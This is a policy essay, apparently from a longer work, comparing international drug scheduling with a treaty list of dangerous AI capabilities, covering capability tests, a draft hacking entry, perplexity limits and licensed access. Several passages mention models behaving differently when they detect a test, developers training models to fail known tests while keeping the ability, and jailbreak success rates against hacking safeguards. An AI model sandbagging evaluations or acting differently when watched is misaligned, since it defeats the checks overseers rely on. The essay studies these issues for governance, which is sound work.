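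A definition by effect would cover any model that gives someone without training in biology substantial help with making a biological weapon. It would apply to new versions, modified copies and models built from scratch, whatever their size. But developers might not know whether a model was covered until they had trained it. They could also disagree about what counts as "substantial" help, as chemists disagree about the American analogue law, and would be less certain still because capabilities are hard to measure.

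Almost any general-purpose model can explain some biology, so the entry would have to specify how much help is too much, for example by comparing it with what a novice could achieve using a search engine and textbooks. Britain's experience with exemptions suggests that if the threshold were too low, governments would need a long list of exceptions for harmless products.

A definition by purpose would prohibit anyone from developing, adapting or supplying an AI system in order to shut down a hospital's computers, even if the system was a simple program that no capability test would flag. Someone who intends such an attack could hardly claim to lack fair warning, and the ban would not cover a security company that tests a hospital's defences with permission. Inspectors could adapt the chemical treaty's check on types and quantities. If a company said it tested hospitals for customers, they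 could ask why its system had attacked thousands of networks without permission.

Purpose is the weakest basis for controlling general-purpose models before anyone misuses them. A developer that releases one usually intends it for lawful work, even if others will use it for attacks. A definition based on purpose would also miss a system that caused harm against its operators' wishes, because no person intended the harm. This problem does not arise under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because chemicals do not act on their own.

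How much uncertainty is acceptable in an entry depends on the consequences of being covered. A broad definition does little harm to a developer covered by mistake if the entry only requires testing a model and reporting the results, but developers should have clear notice if the entry can lead to prison. An AI treaty could therefore reserve criminal penalties for people who act with a harmful purpose and for developers who knew that their model had a listed capability. The knowledge requirement would be similar to the one in *McFadden*.

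The remaining duties could combine definitions by design and by effect. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to test it for listed capabilities. Developers would also have to test smaller models trained on especially sensitive data, such as detailed accounts of experiments with dangerous viruses. If a test suggested that a model met an entry defined by effect, the developer would have to secure the weights and notify the expert committee.

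The committee could then publish a ruling on whether the model was covered. A public register of rulings would give companies the certainty of a named list, while models outside the register would still fall under the general definition. Developers could also request a ruling before release. If the committee ruled that a model was not covered and later reversed that ruling, the new duties should apply only from the date of the reversal, because the developer had relied on the first ruling.

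## Why an AI capability is harder to list than a substance

A definition by effect works only if someone can measure the effect. Drug regulators mostly measure it once per drug. WHO's experts study what morphine does to people, and from then on a police laboratory only has to confirm that a powder contains morphine. An AI capability has no chemical signature, so testers have to measure the effect again for each new model, and the result depends on how they run the test.

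### How the test changes the answer

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which minor changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying them 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

What a model can do can also depend on how much computing time it has. OpenAI trained o1, which it released in September 2024, to work through a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that such a model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time. They add that developers increasingly combine several models with other software, so testing one model alone could miss what the complete system can do.

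Tests also become less reliable as they age. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the training data may have included the older ones. Either way, a list that cited ExploitBench would need to specify the version.

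Chance has a larger effect on test results when testers make only a few attempts. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the pass mark were five in ten, a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would still fall short in about one test in six. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, it would fall short in about 2 per cent of tests.

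A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a capability. A laboratory can show that a powder contains no morphine, but testers can only show that they could not get a model to do something with the prompts, tools and time they used. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Even a good score can understate a model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its latest hacking results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

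### Dose and setting

Someone who knows drug policy might reply that drugs are less predictable than this comparison suggests. The same molecule can relieve pain, cause dependence or kill, depending on the dose, the person and the surroundings. In 1982 the psychologist Shepard Siegel and his colleagues gave a large dose of heroin to rats that had built up a tolerance to it. About a third died when they received it in the same place as their earlier doses, and nearly two-thirds died when they received it somewhere else.

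The drug schedules already allow for some of this variation. For example, Schedule III sets a limit of 100 milligrams per dose for codeine medicines, so it depends on quantity as well as chemistry.

The difference between drugs and AI is one of degree, but it matters in practice. However much heroin's effects vary, a chemist can establish that a sample is heroin, and the controls follow from that. With AI, variation in a model's performance affects whether the controls apply. A model might meet a definition when it has ten hours of computing time but not when it has one. An entry on a capability list would therefore have to state its test conditions as exactly as Schedule III states quantities in milligrams.

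### One model with many skills

A country can ban one drug without restricting others, but restricting a general-purpose model because of one capability restricts its other capabilities too. When Anthropic disabled Fable because of concerns about hacking, its customers also lost a tool for writing, translation and research.

A single capability can serve opposite purposes. A security engineer may ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of software in order to repair it, and a criminal may ask the same question in order to break in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and says that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders when they set thresholds.

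Morphine is dual-use in a similar sense, so drug law controls who can obtain it. AI developers have begun to do the same. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI gives only approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, and monitors their activity. A capability list could require this kind of restricted access instead of a ban. But a pharmacist can rely on a doctor's prescription, while a developer often can't tell whether a user owns the software the model is examining.

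### Whether developers can remove a capability

A list would be much less disruptive if developers could remove a dangerous capability and leave the others intact. Training a model to refuse does not achieve this, because the capability remains. Researchers have tried two more thorough methods. Filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, and unlearning alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge.

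O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which an automatic filter had removed text related to biological threats. They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that the researchers put in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine might regain some of what it lacked.

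Other filtering experiments have had mixed results. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction reduced a model's score on questions about them from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 25. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as training with about 7,000 times less computing power would have. The method became more effective as the models grew, but even the largest was far smaller than today's leading systems.

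Unlearning has been easier to reverse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid eight leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made unlearning harder to reverse by adding random noise to a copy of an unlearned model and then training the copy to imitate the original's answers. In small-scale experiments, the result was about as hard to reverse as training on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

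These studies suggest that removal is plausible for specialised knowledge. A filter can recognise a paper about a virus, but hacking relies on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, so it would probably be harder to remove. If a treaty exempted models whose developers had removed a listed capability, testers should first try to restore that capability through further training and check what the model can do with a search engine.

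### A draft entry for hacking

Breaking into hardened computer networks without human help is a good candidate for a trial entry, because companies and governments have already defined this capability and tested for it. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, for example, by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

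AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of roughly this ability. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for models to find, unlike AISI's earlier cyber ranges.

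The following entry is hypothetical. It borrows from OpenAI's definition and AISI's test, and adds a spending limit and a pass mark.

| Condition | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Capability | Compromising a hardened company network without human help |
| Test | An unpublished simulated network of Zero Energy's standard, with no planted route in |
| Starting point | Some access to internal systems, but no login credentials |
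| Defences | Automatic security controls, but no human defenders |
| Instructions | The general goal only |
| Resources | Up to $1,000 of computing per run, without internet access |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Pass mark for full controls | Success in at least half of ten or more completed runs |
| Pass mark for reporting and tighter security | Any success |

GPT-6 Astra would come under full controls. It solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, so at least six of those runs cost $429 or less. That is enough to pass within the $1,000 limit. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the entry would not cover it on the published evidence. This conclusion is less certain, because AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

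The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full controls | Not covered |
| Limit of $200 per run | Reporting at most | Not covered |
| Larger budget or better prompts | Full controls | Uncertain |
| Start outside the network | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| Add human defenders | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| Safeguards on | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
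| Use Irregular's simulated network attacks instead | Full controls | Full controls |

The spending limit alone can reverse GPT-6 Astra's classification. Its 11 successful runs had a median cost of $429, so fewer than half would fit within a $200 limit. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a median of $168 and would still come under full controls. Both models can break into the network, but they would be classified differently under a $200 limit because GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper to run.

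A limit in dollars also allows some models far more computing than others. AISI's 100-million-token test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One run with Opus costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek. A limit in tokens would avoid this but ignore the cost of an attack, which matters to an attacker. The committee could set the limit in dollars and lower it as prices fall.

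The starting point in the draft entry matches the extra access that AISI's setup error gave the models. If the entry instead required an attack from outside the network, this test would not show whether GPT-6 Astra met it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The model should be tested with its safeguards off because they can fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, but a thief who copied the weights would not face that monitoring. A separate test with safeguards on would still be useful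 for deciding whether a developer may offer the model to the public.

A different test would bring Sol under full controls. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of simulated network attacks on average and Sol in 94 per cent. Yet Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the model could break into a network with strong security controls. The two evaluators presumably define a hardened network differently. The entry would have to define the term, for example by listing the defences a test network must have.

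Someone also has to choose the pass mark, which is partly a political choice. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate before any testing, as in aviation, where critical functions such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testers then only establish whether a system meets that rate. The statistical tools Levy and Perl recommend would not suit a list entry for hacking, because they measure accidental errors rather than deliberate attacks, but the same division of labour would work well. Governments would vote on the pass mark, and the experts could not change it after seeing whose model was about to fail.

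### Precise thresholds and developers who aim below them

A good legal argument supports the draft's level of detail, which may seem excessive for a treaty. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that such a rule could not take effect until it was too late. She wants governments to act before any harm occurs by precisely defining and prohibiting the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as a system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help. Developers would be liable for violating a prohibition whatever they intended.

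Her models are nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile payload of 500 kilograms over a range of 300 kilometres. These figures are less like bans than she suggests, because they mostly determine when officials look more closely. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an informal arrangement on exports. This use of figures supports setting precise thresholds for testing, reporting and inspection, which are also the duties governments would accept most easily.

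In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that lawmakers could write such definitions yet. They argued that the most worrying properties of AI were still "murky and contested", and that regulation should first help the public and government understand them. AISI's tests have since made a precise entry for hacking more realistic. The objection remains strong for a tendency to deceive, since experts still disagree about what the experiments mean.

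A precise definition has a drawback, because developers would know exactly how far they could go. Hernandez compares this to multinationals avoiding as much tax as the law allows, and she fears that companies would treat fines as a business expense. Suppose full controls begin at a 50 per cent success rate and a developer releases a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 99.7 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the model would be almost as dangerous as one that reached the threshold.

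A developer that makes its model worse at hacking to stay under a capability threshold partly serves the treaty's purpose. But a developer could instead train the model to do badly on the known test without making it less capable of hacking. Unpublished test networks and tests by a second institute would make this harder. So would graded duties, which is why the draft entry requires reporting and tighter security after a single success. A vague standard would not solve the problem, since a company's lawyers could argue that almost any model fell outside it.

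### Compute, developers and uses

If capabilities are this hard to measure, the list could use training compute, the most familiar alternative, but that is also harder to measure than it appears. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate artificial training data for it. The model is over the limit only if the compute used to generate the data counts.

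Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a computing threshold would raise. Regulators would have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarts, or the computing a model uses if it continues to learn after release. They would also have to decide what to do if a covered model discovered a more efficient design and the developer used that design to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Jurisdictions could answer differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose the accounting that kept them just under the threshold.

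Training compute is also a poor guide to ability when much of the progress comes from other sources. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, but a California bill that used the 10^26 threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is more useful for deciding which models need testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. Their rules would cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which they estimate would include five to ten firms in the United States. A regulator could then examine everything such a company does, including its unreleased models, protection of trade secrets and defences against sabotage by staff. Annual spending is easier to audit than a model's abilities, and it does not change each time someone invents a new training method.

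This approach would suit a treaty's licensing and inspection duties, much as drug law licenses manufacturers as well as listing drugs. But the proposal concerns national regulation, and an international version would have gaps. A small company or criminal group could add a dangerous capability to a downloaded model while spending far less than the threshold. State laboratories might keep their budgets secret. A list of large developers would also consist mostly of American and Chinese companies, so other countries would in effect be voting on how to regulate two members' industries.

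A list of prohibited uses would restrict what people do with models rather than the models themselves. The EU's AI Act already bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and collecting images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases. Hernandez objects that these bans rely mainly on fines and let companies develop such systems internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that rules on use can burden the many organisations that adopt AI instead of the few that develop it.

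Uses are the right thing to list when the harm depends on a human decision, as with social scoring. But a list of uses, like a definition by purpose, misses the harm an AI system causes by acting against its operators' wishes.

### Limits based on perplexity

Another possibility is to limit a general measure of ability instead of listing each danger separately. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, makes the case for one such measure, perplexity. He argues that much of modern AI's intelligence comes from training models to predict a very large body of text, so improvement at prediction is a good guide to general progress.

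Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity of a model's initial training its pretraining loss.

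Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. As a first step, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

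A limit on perplexity would have some advantages for a treaty. Perplexity is a single number on a continuous scale, so it would not stop being informative at 100 per cent, as a benchmark score does. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute misses.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published his company's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks.

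The most important problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an overall measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

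OpenAI's figures show the same problem over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He fitted a line to 19 openly downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 to predict each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the pattern held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the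 speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, particularly if a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods. The slowdown might still be worthwhile.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be extremely capable. Capability tests can also be gamed, but a developer that deliberately fails one must hide an ability that someone else might find, while a developer that worsens its perplexity score may not have to hide anything a user would notice.

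Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. An international body could reduce this problem by measuring every model on the same secret text and adjusting for the size of the tokens. Ivanov made this adjustment and found that the choice between code and ordinary web text made little difference. OpenAI's test text, which comes from its own code, would not suit a treaty because no rival could check the results.

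The last drawback is that a treaty limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports a concern that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

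Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but readers need not trust Anthropic to accept his main objection, because OpenAI's published figures and Ivanov's study of open models support it. He would keep perplexity as one of several measures and also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are specific capabilities, so his version of a general limit would still need definitions, tests and pass marks like those in the hacking entry.

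## Permitted uses and the harm done by too much control

Under the draft entry for hacking, GPT-6 Astra would face full controls, but hospitals and software companies would still want to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. A capability list therefore needs a rule on permitted uses. Article 4 of the Single Convention sets such a rule for drugs. It requires states to limit every stage, from production and trade to use and possession, "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes".

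Under the preamble to the United Nations treaty, states must also make "adequate provision" to ensure that drugs are available for relieving pain. A hospital's morphine is lawful because its purpose is medical, and manufacturers are supposed to learn from the yearly estimates how much each country's patients need. Boister explains that under the earlier League of Nations treaties, an exporter already needed a certificate from the importing country that the drugs were for medical or scientific use.

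The 1961 convention removed other lawful purposes. The Global Commission on Drug Policy, a group of former presidents and other public figures who favour legal regulation of drugs, describes this change in *Classification of Psychoactive Substances* (2019). The treaties of 1912 and 1925 had also allowed "legitimate" purposes, which included traditional use, but delegates rejected proposals to keep that wording. Countries had 25 years to end traditional uses of cannabis and coca, and 15 years to end "quasi-medical" uses of opium.

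### The shortage of pain relief

The main finding of a 2017 commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, repeated in *Towards opioid access without excess* (Rosa, Knaul and colleagues, 2025), was that the richest tenth of countries had 90 per cent of the world's distributed opioid medicines and the poorest half had 1 per cent. According to a map that the Global Commission on Drug Policy reprinted, supply was 0.2 per cent of the need in Nigeria, 4 per cent in India, 870 per cent in western Europe and 3,150 per cent in the United States.

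The gap has since narrowed. UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that availability per person rose by 263 per cent in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024, while it fell by 15 per cent in rich countries. Poorer countries still had less than 6 per cent as much per person as rich ones in 2024, compared with less than 1.5 per cent in 2015, as calculated from the same figures.

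Patients in severe pain may have gained less than these totals suggest. About a third of the world's pharmaceutical opioids are in preparations often used as cough syrups. UNODC also calculates that the global supply of opioids used only for moderate to severe pain fell by a third between 2012 and 2024, though more careful prescribing in North America probably accounts for some of that fall.

Figures for morphine show little progress. Poorer countries, with over 80 per cent of the world's people, consumed 17 per cent of the morphine used for pain in 2020, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) cites more recent Narcotics Board figures showing that poorer countries consumed 4,750 of the 33,547 kilograms of morphine used directly for palliative care, or 14 per cent.

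The Narcotics Board compares countries by the number of standard daily doses of opioids they consume per million people. The United States consumed 27,709 a day, about 300 times Namibia's 92. The American figure is not a target, because the country's overdose epidemic began in the 1990s, when doctors prescribed opioids for a much wider range of chronic pain. Under the same treaty, some countries have had a severe shortage of opioids and others a disastrous excess.

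### How much of the shortage the treaty causes

Some regions lack morphine for pain relief, although the world has enough. Manufacturers turned about 211,000 kilograms of it into codeine, nearly five times the 43,000 kilograms that the Narcotics Board thinks would bring every region up to a minimal level of pain relief. INCB (2026), the Board's annual report for 2025, suggests two causes of these shortages: some governments underestimate their needs, and humanitarian emergencies cut off supplies.

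A country's estimate caps its imports and manufacture, so a government that repeats last year's low figure keeps supply low. But governments make these estimates themselves and can raise them.

Comparing countries helps to separate the treaty's effect on access to pain relief from other causes. According to the Lancet Commission, Uganda met 11 per cent of its need for pain relief and Nigeria 0.2 per cent, although Nigeria was richer per person and both are bound by the same international rules. Some national rules were also stricter than the treaty required, and Ukraine and India changed theirs without having to leave it. In 2013 Ukraine began letting patients take home a 15-day supply of morphine, and in 2014 India replaced its licensing rules with a single licence, according to Human Rights Watch (2015).

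Lack of money and training also limits access to controlled medicines. PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* describes a WHO survey with respondents from 105 countries. Those in poorer countries commonly reported that limited financing made supplies irregular, and more than a third of all respondents reported legal or regulatory barriers. Rosa and colleagues write that poorer countries often pay more for morphine than rich ones, partly because they buy in small quantities. Manufacturers also have little reason to promote a cheap drug with no patent. UNODC's *Impediments to the Accessibility to and Availability of internationally controlled drugs* lists other obstacles that the Narcotics Board identified in 2015, including poor training, fear of addiction and fear of prosecution.

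The treaty is partly responsible for the fear of prosecution, even where national law is stricter than the treaty requires. WHO has argued that governments paid far more attention to preventing abuse than to ensuring supply, and so passed laws that "consistently and severely impede" access. The treaty probably affects access less through its own permits and estimates than through the national rules it encourages. Easing both the treaty's requirements and the national rules would still leave many patients without morphine, because their hospitals lack money and trained staff.

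### Ketamine, the anaesthetic that stayed off the list

WHO's experts drew on this experience when governments wanted to control ketamine. The drug does not suppress breathing, so medical staff can use it where they have little equipment. The Expert Committee advised three times against listing it, and in 2012 reported concerns that listing would limit emergency surgery and cause "a public health crisis" in countries with no affordable alternative.

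When the Narcotics Board pressed for national controls on ketamine anyway in its report for 2006, WHO's representative warned the Commission that doctors could face an impossible choice between refusing to operate and operating on patients who were fully conscious. In its report for 2009, the Board claimed that ketamine was the substance "most often used for the commission of crime". Hallam and colleagues point out that the Board gave no source.

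The warnings about surgery were predictions, since ketamine had never been listed internationally, but the experience with morphine made them credible. An outside reviewer of WHO's 2012 document predicted that listing would cause a crisis in African countries because the rules for buying internationally controlled drugs are strict. The reviewer also noted that many countries with ketamine problems had already imposed controls at the Narcotics Board's suggestion.

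WHO kept ketamine off the international schedules, but it could not stop national restrictions from spreading. The same thing happened with khat, a plant that people in East Africa and Arabia chew for its mild stimulant effect. WHO concluded in 2006 that khat did not warrant international control, but the Narcotics Board kept urging governments to consider controlling it. Britain banned the plant in 2014, partly to match its neighbours' policies. An AI committee's decision not to list a capability could likewise fail to prevent national restrictions. The treaty could strengthen such decisions by requiring the committee to publish its reasons and by barring the treaty's other bodies from campaigning for restrictions that the committee had rejected.

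### Why removal is harder than listing

Officials are more likely to face public blame for allowing a dangerous drug than for banning a harmless one. The Global Commission on Drug Policy argues that this is why the Commission on Narcotic Drugs usually approves new listings with little debate but resists advice to relax controls or leave a drug alone.

Newspapers add to the imbalance. David Nutt, then the British government's chief adviser on drug classification, reported in 2009 that the press covered one in 250 deaths from paracetamol but every death associated with ecstasy. In the same article he compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and the Global Commission on Drug Policy says he lost his job because of the comparison.

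Dronabinol, a cannabis-related medicine, shows how a request to relax controls can fail without being voted down. The Commission refused in 1989 to move it to a lighter schedule but agreed in 1991. After the Expert Committee recommended a further step down in 2006, the United States argued that the medical evidence was too weak and proposed that the Commission decide by consensus. According to Hallam and colleagues, American officials feared that looser rules would send the wrong signal about cannabis. The chair saw "a lot of nodding" and did not hold a vote. Governments could not appeal, because the Economic and Social Council cannot review a decision not to vote. The Netherlands prompted a vote in 2014, but dronabinol was still in the same schedule in 2019.

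A ban also makes it harder to collect the evidence that would justify lifting it. Under the 1971 treaty, only authorised people in government-approved institutions may study drugs in the strictest schedule, which includes LSD and MDMA. An earlier draft was stricter and would have required prior permission for each study outside the laboratory. Even under the final rule, a researcher who wants to test whether a drug has a medical use must first get approval to handle one that governments have classed as having little or none. The methylone trial shows that research on a listed drug remains possible, but its evidence of a benefit came only after the listing.

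Researchers may also concentrate on the harms that governments already fear. Rosa and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the literature on opioid medicines concerns misuse and addiction, and only 10 per cent concerns lack of access. Legal controls are unlikely to be the only reason, but a committee reviewing an opioid therefore has far more to read about the harms of too little control than about the harms of too much.

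Some institutions gain from keeping controls in place. In the United States, the DEA both enforces drug law and decides which schedule a drug belongs in. Lawrence and Pozen note growing complaints that the agency tried to bias the hearing on moving marijuana to a lighter schedule. The presiding judge cancelled that hearing in January 2025. Industry has often pushed for looser controls, as when drug companies lobbied for lenient rules on their own products before the 1971 treaty.

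An AI company would probably oppose the listing of its own model's capabilities, but once licensed, it could benefit from rules that kept smaller competitors out. Licensing officials and paid evaluators would also lose work if a capability were removed from the list. Controls could therefore outlast their purpose even if everyone acted in good faith.

### Uses an AI exemption would need to cover

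An exemption for "medical and scientific purposes" would be too narrow for a list of AI capabilities. The table lists three uses that an exemption would need to cover, with possible licence holders. This proposal is based on the problems in drug control.

| Use | Why it needs a listed capability | Possible licence holders | Who might miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network defence | To find flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them | Security firms, hospitals, utilities and software companies | Volunteers who maintain free software, and small hospitals |
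| Biomedical research | To study dangerous viruses and design vaccines | Universities and laboratories with biosafety oversight | Scientists at poorer institutions |
| Safety testing | To measure what a model can do without its safeguards | National AI security institutes and approved evaluators | Independent researchers whom developers do not know or trust |

An institution could hold the licence and name the people allowed to use the model. Drug law similarly lets a hospital hold a stock of drugs from which its doctors prescribe. Volunteers could apply through a sponsor, such as a university or a software foundation.

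A closed list of purposes would be easy to enforce but would exclude uses that nobody had thought of. Adding the phrase "other legitimate purposes" would avoid this but encourage false claims of legitimacy. A treaty could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing access for the three uses in the table and letting the expert committee approve others if it publishes its reasons.

The drug treaties provide for simpler controls during humanitarian crises, and the rules for restricted AI capabilities should do the same for emergencies. A hospital whose computers are under attack cannot wait weeks for a licence, so a national authority should be able to grant it supervised access within hours and check the paperwork later.

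### Who gets access now

AI companies already run restricted programmes for cyber capabilities, including Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6.2. These programmes require vetted users, a defensive purpose and some supervision, which are basic terms that a treaty might also adopt. A small group of users is easier to supervise and has fewer accounts that a criminal could steal. But a company that chooses the users itself has a commercial reason to favour large customers.

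The American controls of June 2026 are the clearest evidence of exclusion. They barred foreign nationals whatever their purpose, and at first readmitted only American organisations to Mythos. A hospital abroad could have had the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but it could not use the same tool to examine it. The government also helps choose early users under a voluntary framework, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check how it does this.

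Experience with morphine suggests that formal eligibility would not be enough. A small clinic might qualify for access but have nobody who could complete the application or understand the results. The treaty could let a national security agency or a regional hospital group hold a licence and scan the clinic's systems on its behalf.

Biological capabilities call for a different kind of vetting. A security firm can show that a client asked it to test a network, but a biologist may not know in advance which dangerous details a project will need. Licences could therefore depend on the laboratory's existing biosafety oversight. If filtering dangerous material out of training data works well enough, a developer could give the public a filtered model and let approved laboratories use an unfiltered one.

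### Whether a catastrophe would justify more false alarms

A supporter of strict controls could accept all this and reply that AI is different. Wrongly listing a drug may leave people in pain, but wrongly leaving an AI capability off the list could lead to an engineered pandemic. If the possible harm is that large and irreversible, governments should tolerate many more mistaken listings.

A simple calculation shows the strength of this reply. Let p be the probability that an unrestricted capability causes a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction to everyone who loses a useful tool. The restriction is worthwhile if:

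p × e × H > C

Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as harmful as the restriction, and the restriction would prevent it completely. Governments should then act even if the probability of the catastrophe is just over 0.1 per cent, and waiting for solid proof would be reckless.

If the restriction would prevent only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because a similar model will soon be available for download, the required probability rises to 1 per cent. If it also keeps defenders from repairing their networks, tripling its cost, the required probability rises to 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large possible harm is not enough by itself to justify a restriction.

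Restriction can also do severe and irreversible harm. Health Policy Watch reports that 73.5 million people had serious health-related suffering in 2021, nearly 80 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries. The treaty did not cause all of that suffering, but later reform could not help patients who had already died in pain. People could likewise die if restrictions on AI delayed a vaccine or left a hospital network unrepaired.

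The reply is still right about the most dangerous capabilities, especially in models whose weights a developer is about to publish. But governments that act at a probability of 1 per cent should expect about 99 of every 100 such restrictions to be false alarms. If they list capabilities early, they therefore also have reason to make entries easy to correct.

### Expiry dates, reviews and reports on access

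Drug listings under the Single Convention have no expiry dates, so a drug stays on its schedule until WHO recommends a change and governments accept it. An AI treaty could instead end full controls on a capability after two years unless the expert committee reviewed the entry and governments voted to renew it. Supporters of the restriction would then have to produce current evidence.

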